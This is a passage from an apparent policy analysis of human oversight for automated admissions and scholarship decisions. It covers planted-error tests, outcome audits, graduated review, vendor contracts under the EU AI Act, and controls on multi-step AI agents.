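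Planted errors measure more directly whether reviewers notice mistakes. They also help interpret the override rate. If reviewers catch one planted error in ten and rarely change a correct recommendation, the model probably made about 1,000 mistakes for every 100 overrides.

Small tests are unreliable, though. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors scores 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If the reviewer catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. Testing each reviewer on 100 errors, mixed with several hundred correct cases so that the errors stay fairly rare, would take days. An office could pool the results of all its reviewers, but the average might look acceptable even if one of them catches almost nothing.

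Reviewers may also recognise the test. If the planted errors are crude, such as a refusal for an applicant with perfect marks, a high score is weak evidence that reviewers catch subtle mistakes. Reviewers who know that a test is under way will probably read more carefully than usual. Spreading the test cases through the whole season would help, as long as the software stops every planted refusal from being sent.

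Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, doubts that regulators can verify reviewers' ability to oversee a system, because regulators can observe only the procedure. Bauer also says that reviewers lose this ability when the system works well, and that a provider can certify it only by promising to pay if the oversight fails. Planting errors for reviewers to find is a partial answer, since it tests their ability and gives them practice. But an office can plant only mistakes it has thought of. It is unlikely to have planted the refusal of the applicant who nursed her father, because nobody had foreseen such a case. A promise to pay would also cover unforeseen mistakes, if the applicant could prove that one had happened.

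In an outcome audit, independent readers re-examine finished decisions. Suppose 250 of the 9,000 refusals are wrong, and a panel rereads 100 refusals chosen at random, which takes about 17 hours. The panel should find about three mistakes, but there is a 6% chance that it finds none, in which case the university would announce a clean result. A sample of 100 would also include only about 22 rural applicants, too few to show whether the model treats them worse. The table at the start of this section therefore requires 300 refusals, half of them from rural applicants.

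An audit of this kind checks the decisions but doesn't show whether the reviewers are paying attention. While the model is excellent, the decisions will pass the audit even if nobody reads a file, and the university will find out only after the model gets worse that its reviewers had stopped paying attention. The panel may also share the old committee's prejudices. An inspector who can use only two measures should probably choose planted errors and an outcome audit, because planted errors would expose inattentive reviewers and the audit would catch mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

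### Graduated review

The level of human review can change over time. Suppose a regulator lets an AI system prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

This puts the most human attention where people know least about the system. However, the samples are small. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that error rate has about a 5% chance of making no serious errors in 100 cases. If they find none in 500 cases, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. That may be good enough for an acne cream, where the patient can see a bad reaction and stop using it.

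Automated feedback on homework is also frequent, low-stakes and easy to correct. A teacher could approve every comment on the first 100 essays, read the comments on the next 400 after students have received them, and then check 20 comments a week. If 1% of comments are seriously wrong, a sample of 20 will include none of them in about four weeks out of five, so the teacher should add up the results over a term.

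The scheme suits admissions and scholarships much less well. A university decides on all its applicants within a few weeks, once a year, and cannot wait to see how the first 100 turn out. A later review would find mistakes only after the places had gone. The first 100 applications might also include only 20 rural ones. Once the university reached the last stage, most refusals would be solely automated, contrary to paragraph 26 of the Recommendation.

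A university could still use the idea before launch by running the model on several hundred old applications and having staff check every result. It should also decide in advance what would send the system back a stage. Any new version of the model should go back automatically, because 500 cases without errors are evidence only about the version that produced them.

### Review time, error rates and foreign vendors

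Thorough review can preserve some of the savings that justified the system, though vendors and managers may object that it destroys them. In the scholarship example, a six-minute check of every application takes the university about 40% less time than reading them all from scratch. It seems fair that whoever gains from the saving, here the university, should pay for the checking. This is harder to apply to a school whose ministry has already cut the staff budget by the full amount the vendor promised, but there the ministry should pay because it has taken the saving.

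It is less clear who should set the acceptable error rate. If nobody else does, the vendor sets it by choosing the software's default cut-off. A standards committee cannot settle this by measuring more carefully because, as Langer and colleagues point out, no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

At a public university, the governing board is probably the right body to set the acceptable error rate, if it decides in public and hears from applicants. It should first find out how reliable the old process was. Two groups of readers could each judge the same 200 applications, which would take about 67 hours. If they disagreed on 30 of them, the board could not reasonably require the model to be wrong only once in a thousand cases, because its own readers could not agree on which decisions were wrong.

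A school may buy from a foreign vendor that built its product on another company's general-purpose model. Under the AI Act, as Punzi and colleagues explain, the model's developer owes the vendor only high-level information. The developer gives the detailed account of training methods and design choices to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. The Act also provides for written agreements between the two companies, but the school is not a party to them and cannot make either company disclose more.

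The school can still ask for things that reveal no trade secrets, such as a test account, the same version of the software for the whole school year, logs it can copy, and the right to end the contract without a penalty. If suing abroad is unrealistic, the school could pay in instalments, each due only after the software has passed a test on essays that its teachers have already marked.

### AI agents that take many steps

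Most rules on oversight assume that a system produces an output and a person then considers it. An AI agent instead carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of steps. An agent handling scholarship applications might find missing transcripts, convert foreign grades, write to schools with questions and then recommend a decision.

If the agent takes 30 steps per application, it takes 300,000 steps in all. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 833 hours and would understand very little. But checking only the final recommendation is risky too. If each step has a 1 in 200 chance of going wrong, independently of the others, and the agent never corrects itself, about 14% of applications, or 1,400, will contain at least one mistake. Some of these mistakes won't affect the result, but a wrongly converted grade could, and the recommendation would look reasonable to a reviewer who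 saw only the converted figure.

Some steps also have effects before anyone makes a decision. If the agent writes to a headteacher that a pupil's transcript looks forged, the message harms the pupil even if a reviewer later awards the scholarship. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's output from an agent's decision and from its action, and want controls that apply when the agent acts. The scholarship office, for example, could let the agent search and calculate freely but require a person's approval before it contacts anyone outside the university. They also want the record to include every handover of work between agents, so that an investigator can trace the source of a wrong grade.

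*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework with a checklist for organisations, includes limits on what an agent may decide and thresholds at which the system must stop or call a person. It also recommends using AI to assist with oversight when people reach the limits of their capacity. This is sensible when there are 300,000 steps to oversee, but a university could abuse the recommendation by giving its reviewers 72 seconds per file and then claiming they had reached their limits. An inspector should therefore ask whether more staff would have solved the problem.

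The checklist also includes benchmarking the overseeing AI, which an office could do with planted errors, just as it tests people. It matters whether the agent and its checker rely on the same underlying model, a factor Bauer includes in an analysis of liability. If the checker catches 90% of the 1,400 faulty applications, 140 remain. If half the faults come from a weakness both systems share, and the checker misses all of those but catches 90% of the rest, 770 remain.

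AESIA's guide reasonably states that the less a person can oversee such a system, the more demanding the other checks must be. The draft European standard has a clause for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. That clause may be necessary for software that reacts in milliseconds, but a scholarship office would struggle to rely on it, because a refusal letter can wait until someone has read the application.
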